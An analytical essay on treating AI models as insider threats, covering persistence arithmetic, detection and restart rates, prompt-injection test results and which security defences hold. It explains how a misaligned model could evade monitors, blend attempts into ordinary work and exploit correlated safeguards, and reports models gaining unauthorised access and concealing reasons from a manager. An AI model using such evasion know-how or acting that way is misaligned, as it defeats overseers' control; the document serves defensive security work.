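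In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy no longer specifies fixed lists of controls for more capable future models, because the company had found such lists too rigid. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

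The industry-wide recommendations are far more demanding. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can do or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams, a developer make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends protecting weights against theft at roughly RAND's fourth security level. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone, because if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

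Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and the company had started those projects by April 2026. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, whom it defines as "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The 2025 list of attackers did not mention AI systems, although the same policy required a separate case about misaligned models once models could do the work of a junior researcher.

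Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (2026) took effect in July and was still current on 2 December 2026. The changes listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concern capability thresholds, the dates that reports cover, redactions and governance, so the company's position on insiders appears much the same as in February. Anthropic wants the industry to be able to withstand an insider with full access, but doesn't guarantee that it can do so itself. Customers and regulators should ask which insiders a company means when it says it "protects against insiders".

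### Broad access and large numbers

AI models are difficult to place in a profile because companies have usually given broad access only to small groups. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, explains the problem in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. Facebook has an enormous number of users, any of whom might be hostile, but they need to do only a few things, so the company can rely on software that enforces fixed rules. For example, the software must never let a user read a stranger's private messages, whatever she types into a new post, and it can enforce this rule without an employee checking each post.

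Facebook's engineers need much broader access, because they have to change the software and repair the machines that hold the data. Fixed rules can't cover everything they might legitimately do, so companies require a second engineer to approve sensitive commands and ask colleagues to review new code before it reaches a system with private data. This takes a lot of human work, but it is manageable because there are far fewer engineers than users. Shlegeris notes that engineers also get few chances to experiment with the safeguards, because a company that catches one trying can fire them or call the police.

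An AI model that does an engineer's job may need an engineer's access, and a company can run many more copies of the model than it has engineers. Shlegeris says the threat "combines the hard parts of both problems". If a company has 1,000 engineers who each spend an hour a day reviewing work, and 20,000 agents that each produce something a day that takes an hour to review, its staff can check one piece of the agents' work in twenty. The company can hire more reviewers, check less, or let other models do the checking, but if it uses other models, it has to profile them as possible attackers too.

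Shlegeris found that security staff at AI companies often expected to treat models as outsiders and restrict them to small, carefully secured interfaces. He thinks this approach will fail once models do open-ended engineering work, but he says he isn't sure. He offers no measurements, and his argument depends on how much access the work requires.

Running many copies of one model also changes what happens after an attempt fails. A commenter on Shlegeris's post compared a hundred human developers with a hundred agents that run on the same model. If one developer repeatedly puts unsafe code into use, the company can dismiss her and lose 1% of its team. If one agent does so, the other 99 might too because they share its model, so any remedy has to apply to them all. This makes a failure harder to correct, although a successful correction reaches every copy at once.

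### Who pays for the model's attempts

The defender usually pays for an internal model's computing time. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model to write software and automate engineering work. The company was paying for the chips and electricity whether or not the model did what staff wanted.

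Friction usually burdens the attacker, but when the attacker is a model that the defender runs, the defender bears the expense. Suppose a model needs a hundred tries to get past a tedious safeguard, and each try uses 10 cents of computing time. The defender pays the $10. If the safeguard also slows down the model's legitimate work, the defender pays for that too.

A defender that pays for a model's computing time has some control over the model. It can limit the time for each task, record what the model reads and writes, and shut it down. No employer has that much control over an employee, who can keep thinking about an attack outside working hours. A strict limit on computing time also limits the number of attempts, provided that it is low enough and the model can't get more time elsewhere. Most companies set the limit to control their spending, so it may still allow thousands of attempts.

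The defender does not always pay for an AI model's attacks. When a company sells access to a model, its customers pay for the computing time, and if a model copied itself to outside machines, somebody else would pay. An outsider may also take control of a model that the defender runs, for instance by planting instructions in a document the model reads. The outsider then chooses the aim, but the defender still pays for most of the attempts.

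### Where the comparison with employees holds

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) draw on experience in personnel security, the work of ensuring that trusted staff deserve that trust. Martin once headed the authority now called NPSA, and Mercer works on AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Their definition is close to the one NPSA dropped in 2023.

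Martin and Mercer describe human and AI insiders by the same six characteristics: intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing, access and competence. Several of these overlap with the eight entries above, but timing is a useful addition. Most known human insiders turned harmful after joining, and Martin and Mercer expect that a model could likewise change after deployment because it meets new data, well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions, or someone tampers with it. A profile written at deployment can therefore go out of date even if the model's permissions stay the same.

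Permissions tend to grow. Employees who change roles often keep their old access, which people in security call *privilege creep*. According to Martin and Mercer, a model might gain more access by telling a systems manager that it couldn't do its work otherwise. The request could be hard to refuse, especially as the claim would often be true.

A model may also know a lot about the defences. Martin and Mercer point out that its training data probably included every published insider case. In an earlier RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, they predicted flatly that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones, which seems too confident. A model can read faster than any employee and may recognise patterns in how people monitor it, but its operator can log its work far more completely than an employer can watch a person, and can run the same model through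 thousands of trial situations. Martin and Mercer themselves suggest that an organisation with enough resources might evaluate a model in a day, while judging a person reliably takes much longer.

The comparison between employees and AI models is weakest on punishment. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning a model as the equivalent of disciplining an employee. Decommissioning removes a model that has done harm, but there is little reason to assume that the prospect discourages one that hasn't. For deterrence, Martin and Mercer instead propose telling outsiders that an attempt to recruit or manipulate the organisation's AI will fail and that the organisation will expose it.

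In a June 2026 memorandum for Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo and colleagues put more weight on the similarities between human insiders and AI models. Their human examples include an FBI official who passed counterintelligence to a foreign state and a network engineer who locked San Francisco's administrators out of parts of the city's network. In each case the insider's job provided the access that made the harm possible, and deployment can give a model such access too. They add that models may pose the greater risk, because organisations already have programmes for detecting human insiders but mostly lack them for AI.

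They want the US government to adapt those programmes. Agencies would test each model in conditions like those of its actual job, monitor it continuously, block harmful actions, and add controls in case a model gets past both the tests and the monitoring. Agencies would also decide in advance what behaviour disqualifies a model from access. Most of this is sensible however one thinks of AI models. But "functionally indistinguishable" describes only part of the profile, because a model and a clerk who have the same access and can do the same damage still differ in their patience, the number of attempts they can make, what they can lose and who pays. Revoking a model's access stops it but doesn't frighten it, so a rule that relies on people's fear of losing their clearance needs a substitute when it applies to a model.

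### Objections to treating a model as an insider

The most practical objection is that models don't need broad access. One commenter on Shlegeris's post guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from an internal AI with no more than 20% of the access, and let it ask when it needed more. Another pointed out that a model can request permission for each task, down to particular database rows. A person who had to do this a thousand times in a row would resign. Models' tolerance for tedium makes friction a poor defence against them, but it also lets the defender impose very fine-grained permissions without wearing anyone out.

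Others expected companies to abandon such arrangements under commercial pressure, since an agent that can do a whole job by itself is cheaper and easier to use. Someone replied under the same post that companies face this pressure with human developers too. Developers could work faster with unlimited control of a company's live systems, yet most companies don't give it to them. Companies already have one person write code and another approve it, and could do the same with agents.

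That separation may be weaker than it looks if every agent runs on the same model. One commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to rob their employer, but would find it much easier if they shared one brain and only pretended to be two people. A company could use models from different developers, or keep people involved in the most important approvals.

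How much narrow permissions help probably depends on the job. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need to see the payroll, but one diagnosing why a large service keeps failing may need the code, logs and settings of a dozen systems, and nobody can say in advance which ones. Narrow permissions are therefore a convincing objection for routine work and much less so for the open-ended engineering that Shlegeris has in mind. In either case, the reviewer can list what the particular agent can read, change and send instead of worrying about AI in general.

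A different objection is that a model is a tool and has no intentions to defend against. One critic of Shlegeris's post called AI the next step in automation after scripts and macros, and said that treating it as an insider misunderstood how IT departments work. Martin and Mercer partly agree, arguing that language models lack consciousness in the human sense and that seemingly deceitful behaviour can result from statistical prediction and ambiguous instructions. In one of their examples, a model in an experiment traded on an inside tip and hid its reasons from its manager. Its instructions had only suggested that management disapproved of insider trading, but an employee would have understood at once that her job was at stake.

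If a model misbehaves because of an unclear instruction, rewriting the instruction is easier than building a new defence, so it makes sense to check the instructions first. But the threat model does not depend on the AI's intentions. An ordinary script that meets a locked file reports an error and stops, whereas an AI agent may look for another way to finish the task, so merely making an action harder is a poor defence. After Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of the problems.

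The most fundamental objection is to running such a system at all. According to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *non-adversarial principle*, one should not build a system that searches for ways around its safeguards. On this view, someone who is calculating how long a safeguard will hold against their own AI has already made the important mistake, because they should have built an AI that doesn't try to get around it.

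This is sound advice for developers, and it helps correct the impression the profile can give that a hostile model is a normal operating condition. Unlike a bank, which can't get rid of burglars, a company can decide not to run a model. But it is hard to know whether a developer has followed the principle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", which still leaves some chance of it. Training a model to finish difficult tasks can also unintentionally teach it to work around obstacles.

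A reviewer usually arrives after someone else has built or bought the model, so they can't settle the matter by pointing to the principle, but they can still use it to decide how to respond to what they find. If a model might conceivably keep trying to get past its safeguards, the reviewer should ask whether those safeguards would hold. If tests show that it regularly keeps trying, the sensible response is to remove its access until someone has fixed the model, not just to add another safeguard.

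## Calculating what persistence buys

Herley's profit condition averages over a whole population of victims. An attacker with one target can apply the same reasoning to one attempt at a time. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the value of success to the attacker, and c what the attempt costs her. Another attempt is worth making as long as

pV > c

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the adversary needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. At a cost of c per attempt, her expected cost is c/p, so persisting is worthwhile if the value of success, V, is greater than c/p.

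Suppose that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.1% and c, the cost of an attempt, is $5. The expected cost of a success is then $5,000. A $2,000 prize isn't worth pursuing, because each $5 attempt returns only $2 on average, but a $10 million prize is well worth it, because each attempt returns an average of $10,000.

If the defender makes every attempt ten times as expensive, the expected cost of a success rises to $50,000. This puts off anyone who would have paid between $5,000 and $50,000, but not the attacker with $10 million at stake. She would give up only if an attempt cost more than $10,000, which is 2,000 times the original price.

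Failure doesn't deter her either, as long as p stays the same. After 900 failed attempts she has spent $4,500, which she can't recover by stopping, and the next $5 attempt still has an expected return of $10,000.

Testers can measure c/p directly by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, does this, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's own long test runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, so a c of $5 is realistic for an automated attack.

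If the defender pays for a misaligned model's computing time, c is close to zero for the model, and any p above zero justifies another attempt. The model may not weigh costs against gains. In either case, the outcome depends on how many attempts it gets and how likely each is to work.

### How small chances add up

If each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and the attempts are independent, all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

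1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. For any small per-attempt probability p, an attacker needs roughly 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance.

An employee who makes one attempt every working day needs about four years to make 1,000 attempts and twelve to make 3,000. An AI agent that makes 1,000 attempts a day needs three days to make 3,000. If the defender doubles the time each attempt takes, the agent needs six days, while the employee may well retire or change jobs before she succeeds.

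By the same formula, to keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once below 5% over 100,000 attempts, p must be less than about 1 in 2 million. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts lets through 1 in 1,000, which is about 2,000 times too many.

### What detection changes

So far nobody has noticed the attacker. Let d be the detection rate, and assume that whoever notices an attempt stops her before the next one. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. It succeeds, with probability p. It fails and someone notices, with probability (1 − p)d. Or it fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and she is back where she started. If S is her chance of succeeding before anyone stops her, then

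S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

which gives

S = p/(p + d − pd)

This calculation counts an attempt as a success even if someone notices it as it happens. That is right for a stolen secret but too pessimistic for damage the defender can undo.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of being detected (d), the attacker's overall chance of success (S) is about 2%. Although 19 out of 20 attempts go unnoticed, detection stops her after about 20 attempts on average, and she needs about 1,000 to succeed. If d is 0.1%, the same as p, her overall chance is 50%.

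S depends almost entirely on the ratio of d to p. To hold S at 2%, the defender needs to notice attempts about 50 times as often as they succeed. A safeguard that only makes attempts take more effort changes neither d nor p. An attacker who makes her attempts look like ordinary work lowers d, which helps her as much as raising p with a better method.

Current AI agents are not especially stealthy. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested them in simulated networks and found that they set off warnings and touched honeypots, which are decoys with no legitimate use, so any contact with one suggests an intruder. Those agents had to break in and find their way around. An agent that already works inside a company's systems has less need to do either, so it could be detected much less often.

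### Starting again after detection

The 2% figure depends on detection ending the attack for good. Suppose instead that the attacker can start again each time someone stops her. If she gets r runs, each with a chance S of success, her overall chance is

1 − (1 − S)^r

With S at 2%, she has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 50 runs. This is the same chance she had after 1,000 attempts with no detection, because 50 runs of about 20 attempts come to roughly 1,000 attempts. The defender has raised the alarm about 50 times but barely reduced her chance of success.

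A human insider rarely gets 50 runs, because her employer dismisses her and she loses her access. A state can recruit someone else, but that takes time, and only a few people have the access it needs.

Shutting down one copy of an AI model doesn't change the model itself, so an attacking model can get another attempt by default. This happens when a company shuts down an agent that tried to reach a restricted file, then starts a new copy or leaves the others running unchanged.

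If the company instead stops every copy at the first detection, the chance of success stays at about 2%, almost regardless of how many copies were running, because all their attempts count towards the same total. The chance rises to about 6% if the company waits for a third detection, and 18% if it waits for a tenth. Stopping every copy is expensive, especially when the alarm is false, so a company will be tempted to remove one copy and keep the rest.

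The defender can let the other agents continue more safely if it learns from each detection. Suppose it repairs enough after each one to halve p. The chance of success is then about 2% in the first run, 1% in the second and 0.5% in the third, and the total stays below 4% even with unlimited restarts. An alarm is therefore far more useful if someone finds out what the agent was trying to do and closes that route.

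### How well the formula fits measured attacks

All this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. The best published data on repeated attempts come from tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI model will read, such as an email, hoping the model will follow them. The model is the target in these tests and the attacker is an outsider, so we can learn little from the success rates about how often a misaligned model would succeed. But they show what happens when someone repeats an attack hundreds of times.

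The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic reports test results for new models in documents called system cards. Its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives success rates after 1 and 200 attempts, and its July card for Claude Opus 5 does much the same. The security company Gray Swan supplied the attacks for all three models. In the coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table compares the results with the formula's predictions, which are based on the success rate of a single attempt.

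| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, extra safeguards | 2.09% | 200 | 99% | 37.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, extra safeguards | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 10% |

The formula's estimate is close after ten attempts but far too high after 100 or 200. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If attempts succeeded 14% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate would be 7%, but no number of attempts would breach more than half the scenarios. On Opus 4.8, all 200 attempts failed in 17 of the 40 coding scenarios.

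The environment a model works in can affect an attacker's chances more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200.

So when p is an average, persistence helps an attacker less against a typical target than the formula suggests. This is good news for a defender with one well-protected route to a file, but less so for a defender with several. If each route independently has a 32.5% chance of being breached, as in Opus 5's coding scenarios, an attacker who can try four routes has a 79% chance of breaching at least one. A defender also can't tell from an average success rate whether their own system is one that attackers never breach.

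### Attackers who learn

Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises p over time. In a test reported in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan ran two versions of its automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios. It had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the newer one in 90.93%. The number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 27 to all 40. The older version's 2.68% is higher than the 0.56% in the July card, partly because Anthropic now counted cases in which another safeguard had passed the request to an older model.

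Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios it then attacked. It adds that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both are good reasons not to expect outsiders to succeed 91% of the time. The first is much weaker for an insider, who may use the system every day, and the second depends on whether she can practise unobserved.

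How fast an attacker learns depends partly on whether she can tell that she has failed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let AI models answer difficult questions repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, retrying raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they did not. Without this feedback, more than nine in ten runs on four of the five sets of tasks ended because the model kept giving much the same answer.

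These tests covered mathematics, medicine, programming and general knowledge rather than attacks, and feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on three of the five sets. But they suggest that 1,000 attempts by a model with no feedback may contain only a handful of different ideas. A safeguard that replies "access denied" helps the attacker more than one that gives no sign of whether the attempt worked, although it also helps honest users who have made a mistake.

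Attackers don't know p in advance, so a long run of failures might persuade them that there is no way in. Suppose the attacker with $10 million at stake thinks it equally likely that p is 0.1% and that it is zero. After 3,000 failures, she should think there is about a 5% chance that a way in exists. The next attempt is then worth about $470 to her and still costs $5, so she continues. She should stop only after about 7,600 failures, which will have cost her $38,000. By then, she would almost certainly have found a way in if there were one. A defence against an attacker like this has to withstand her attempts, because it can't rely on discouraging her.

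Defenders face the same uncertainty. After a public test in which some 6,000 prompt-injection attempts all failed, the programmer Willison (2026) still advised against relying on such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might get through. Even without a better method, an attacker might succeed by making more attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the probability of success per attempt, p, could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. For 6,000 attempts, this upper limit is 0.05%, which would give an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in another 1,000 attempts.

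### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker can spend the same money on many short attempts or a few long ones. For AI models, an attempt's length is usually measured in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI found that the success rate on its hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of that number adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

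On these figures, short attempts seem to be a better use of tokens. The attacker can make 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each with the 50 million that one long attempt uses. If the short attempts are independent, her chance of at least one success is 72%, against 30% for the single long attempt.

But some attacks don't fit into a short attempt. AISI's test *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If p is zero for a 2-million-token attempt, making a thousand such attempts achieves nothing. AISI also found that models solved about 8% of its narrower hacking tasks only when given between 10 and 50 million tokens.

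Once each attempt is long enough, an attacker may need only a few. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts in early 2026. If each further attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. AISI's evaluators took the result to mean that the model could attack small company networks with weak security, so it is weaker evidence about well-defended ones.

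McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compared the two strategies by spending a fixed number of tokens on either one long run or ten shorter ones. On TerminalBench, a set of practical computing tasks, ten short runs raised the average success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%, but only when the total budget was several million tokens. Restarting helped newer models less, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it did slightly worse than one long run. As models get better at using a long attempt, the number of attempts becomes a poorer measure of persistence, so defenders should also consider the total amount of work.

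AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that would take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. A defender can therefore put long attacks by an internal model out of reach by limiting the tokens it can use in each run, as long as the model can't save its progress and resume in the next run.

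AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and that the person running the model needed no particular skill. But more tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models levelled off on the 32-step attack before reaching 100 million. On a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. An attacking model can usually do this by trying to open a file or log in to an account.

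### Layers that fail together

Organisations often respond to persistence by adding safeguards. If two safeguards each let through 1 attempt in 100 and fail independently, only 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. Over 1,000 attempts, adding the second safeguard would then reduce the attacker's chance of getting through at least once from near certainty to about 10%.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. In general, the chance of passing both is

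P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(A) is the chance of passing the first layer and P(B | A) is the chance of passing the second for an attempt that has already passed the first. Suppose both layers are AI monitors built on the same model. Whatever fools one will probably fool the other, so P(B | A) could be close to 1, and the second layer adds almost nothing.

Even independent layers add little if the attacker can defeat them one at a time. Suppose two locks have 100 possible codes each. If she has to enter both codes together and learns only whether the pair is right, she may need up to 10,000 tries. If the first lock stays open once she has solved it, she needs at most 200. A reviewer therefore has to check whether an attacker keeps her progress after each layer.

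Anthropic's tests show that a layer of defence can stop most attempts but still not stop a persistent attacker. When the longer-trained attacker faced Opus 5, adding detectors that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions cut the success rate per attempt from 90.93% to 18.21%. Yet the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The detectors raised the average number of attempts per success from about one to between five and six, which matters little to an attacker allowed 200 attempts. In the May tests of Opus 4.8 operating a computer, safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 7.14% to 5.11% but made no statistically significant difference to the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts.

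Combining different layers worked much better in Anthropic's tests of web browsing. The company paired the detectors with a separate program that blocks dangerous actions by the model, and argued that an attack would have to defeat both independently. In July, none of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with both layers in place, compared with 3.7% without them. Checking both inputs and outputs is a sensible way to avoid shared weaknesses. But the attacker had only ten attempts per scenario, and the combined result can't show whether the two layers fail independently.

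One safeguard can weaken another. When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, they can pass it to the older Opus 4.8, which is less capable of causing harm but easier to fool with hidden instructions. In the September coding test with the longer-trained attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the filters decided which requests each model received, and Opus 4.8 did no worse in a separate test with a fixed set of attacks. Still, multiplying the failure rates of the filter and Fable 5.1 to estimate the risk would have left out the attacks that succeeded through Opus 4.8.

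## Sorting defences: which lose their value and which hold

Patience helps an attacker more against some defences than others. Someone who waits long enough can get past an hourly limit on guesses, but waiting won't give her remote access to a computer that isn't on a network. Keeping the computer off the network does not, however, protect it from a technician who works at it every day.

A defence can lose its value in two ways. The attacker may continue past the point where the designer expected her to stop, or she may already have what the defence requires. Reviewers need to check for both, because a change that fixes one often doesn't fix the other.

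### Impossible or just tedious

In its April 2026 guidance for security teams, Anthropic named four defences that get their value from friction: extra hops between machines, rate limits, non-standard ports, and login codes sent by text message. It preferred defences that hold against an attacker with unlimited patience, such as credentials bound to hardware, access tokens that expire, and network paths that don't exist. Anthropic says it prioritised its advice by what it had seen hold up or weaken, but gives no measurements for individual defences.

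Anthropic's guide *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) gives reviewers a question to ask about any defence: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" *Zero trust* means checking every request as if it came from a stranger, even when it comes from the organisation's own network.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a commentary on the guide, questions whether an AI attacker has unlimited time, because running a model costs money. The commentator keeps reaching usage limits and having to pay to continue. The objection is fair for attackers who pay their own bills, and a tedious defence may still deter a criminal. It is much weaker for a state, and has almost no force for a misaligned model whose operator pays for the computing time.

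The question also misses the misuse of access that an insider already has. Suppose a company replaces its passwords with hardware keys. It is now nearly impossible for a thief in another country to log in as the archive employee, so the keys pass the test. But the employee can plug in her own key and open the same files as before. A reviewer therefore also has to ask whether someone could get past the defence with only what her job gives her. In its announcement of the same guide, Anthropic warns that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold.

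### An argument from 1883

French officers were already disagreeing about tedious defences in the 1880s. Some authorities held that a military cipher only had to keep the enemy busy for three or four hours, because by then the orders would be out of date. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs gave two reasons why this was wrong. Some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as one from the commander of a besieged town to the relieving army. And once the enemy has worked out the key to one message, he can immediately read every later message in that key.

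The second reason applies to many defences that rely on friction. If a tedious step leaves the attacker with something she can reuse, such as a password or a map of the network, she only has to do it once. A defender who multiplies four hours by the number of messages will badly overestimate the protection.

Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher to be unbreakable in practice, even if it could be broken in theory. He had reason to doubt that the French ciphers of his day met this standard. One Sunday during the Russo-Turkish War, the War Ministry received a coded dispatch while the official in charge of the ciphers was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading it without the key, and the son managed it in a few hours.

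In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) used the term *work factor* for the comparison between the effort an attack takes and the attacker's resources. In their example, a four-letter password is stronger against an attacker who types guesses by hand than against one who has a large computer make them.

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure systems but left the work factor, the effort needed to break a defence, off the main list because it applied "only imperfectly" to computers. Systematic guessing can't defeat many computer defences, so an attacker has to find an indirect way in, such as waiting for a hardware fault or searching for a programming error. Nobody could reliably estimate how long that would take. For example, an attacker might need a million years to guess a password but only an afternoon to find a programming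 error that bypasses it.

Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, found that work-factor calculations had become routine for choosing passwords and encryption keys, where the arithmetic is easy. Yet when Saltzer published a new list of principles with Frans Kaashoek in 2009, he left the work factor out. Smith suspects that it involves too many subtle trade-offs to make a short, easily applied rule. The difficulty that Saltzer and Schroeder raised remains, and it is the main reason to distrust any single figure for how hard a whole system is to attack.

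### What patience and access take away

The table sorts ten defences by the value they lose to patience and to access. The patience column covers an outsider who keeps trying, and the access column covers an insider with an ordinary job, whether a person or an AI agent. The entries are judgements about typical installations, and a particular one may do better or worse.

| Defence | What it assumes about the attacker | Lost to patience | Lost to inside access |
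|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate limit** | She has a deadline or gets bored | Most of its value, unless there is also a cap on total tries | Most of it, if her work stays under the limit |
| **Extra network hops** | Each step costs her a lot of effort | Most of it, unless each hop demands a new credential | Any hops that her job already takes her through |
| **Non-standard port** | She looks only in the usual places | Nearly all | All |
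| **SMS code** | She won't trouble to trick this victim or intercept the message | Much of it | All, on her own account |
| **Secret design** | She can't find out how the system works | Much of it, gradually | Nearly all |
| **Being harder than the next target** | She would accept another target | All, if her target is fixed | All, if her target is fixed |
| **Hardware-bound credential** | She doesn't have the device | Little | All, on her own account |
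| **Expiring token** | She finds only old tokens, or is slow to use a new one | Little, unless she can keep stealing new ones | All, while her access lasts |
| **Absent network path** | She can't create one | Little | Little, unless she can change the network |
| **Access never granted** | She can't get anyone to grant it | Little | Little, unless she can change permissions |

### Defences that lose most

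A *rate limit* caps how often someone can do something. Suppose a door has 10,000 possible codes and accepts five guesses an hour. Someone who never leaves the keypad can try them all in 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. That is too long for a burglar, but a program guessing the code to a forgotten server may be able to continue for years.

A cap on the total number of guesses is much stronger than a rate limit. If a door with a four-digit code locks after ten wrong guesses until somebody resets it, the attacker's chance of getting in is 1 in 1,000, however long she waits. This holds only if whoever resets the lock first asks why it locked. Otherwise each reset gives her ten more guesses, and the cap only slows her down, as a rate limit would.

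An insider usually has the access code, so limits on guessing it don't affect her. Limits on copying data might, but the company has to set them high enough for people to work. A clerk who may open 50 customer records a day can open 10,000 in 200 working days without exceeding her limit.

*Extra hops* are machines that an intruder has to pass through to reach the one she wants. This defence relies on each hop taking time and concentration, which was a reasonable assumption about a person working by hand. A hop's value now depends mainly on whether it requires something new from her. If one stolen password opens nine machines in a row and the tenth requires a credential that isn't stored on any of them, the tenth provides nearly all the protection and the others do little more than add time. An insider may also start several hops in. A network administrator, for example, might pass through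 most of them in her normal work.

A *port* is a numbered entrance to a computer, and each common service has a usual number. Some administrators move a service to an unusual port to hide it from attackers. This avoids many automated attacks. According to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an empty server that listens on the common ports would probably receive hundreds of thousands of them a day. But a program that checks a hundred ports a second can try all 65,536 in 11 minutes, and an insider can find the number in her own computer's settings without scanning.

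A code sent by text message, or *SMS code*, is a second proof of identity after the password. It stops a thief who has only bought a list of stolen passwords. But attackers can intercept text messages or trick the account holder into typing the code into a fake login page. Most criminals won't go to this trouble for most victims, for the reasons Herley gave, but an attacker who wants one person's account can try a different pretext every week. The code doesn't stop an insider from misusing her own account, because she receives it on her own phone. It still helps keep her out of her colleagues' accounts, much as it does any other attacker, although she may sit close to their phones.

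*Secrecy about the design* is the defence Kerckhoffs is best known for attacking. He required that a cipher system be able to fall into enemy hands without causing harm. By "system" he meant the tables, code books and machines; the key would stay secret. Many officers would have to carry the equipment, so the enemy could capture it in any engagement. He added that one could reach this conclusion without suspecting any employee of disloyalty.

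Kerckhoffs's rule that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret matters even more when employees are under suspicion. Staff learn how a system works by using it, and an AI model that maintains the system may have read all its documentation. Once a design leaks, it can't be made secret again, and a company may need years to replace it, whereas it can replace a leaked key in minutes. Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* points out that Kerckhoffs also required keys that users could change at will, which people who quote his rule about secrecy often forget.

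An organisation can still keep its designs secret. Petitcolas explains that the rule only requires designers to treat the method as public when they create it. Keeping it secret afterwards may mean that an outsider needs some more time and a few extra attempts. A reviewer can accept that small benefit as long as the rest of the assessment assumes the attacker already knows the design.

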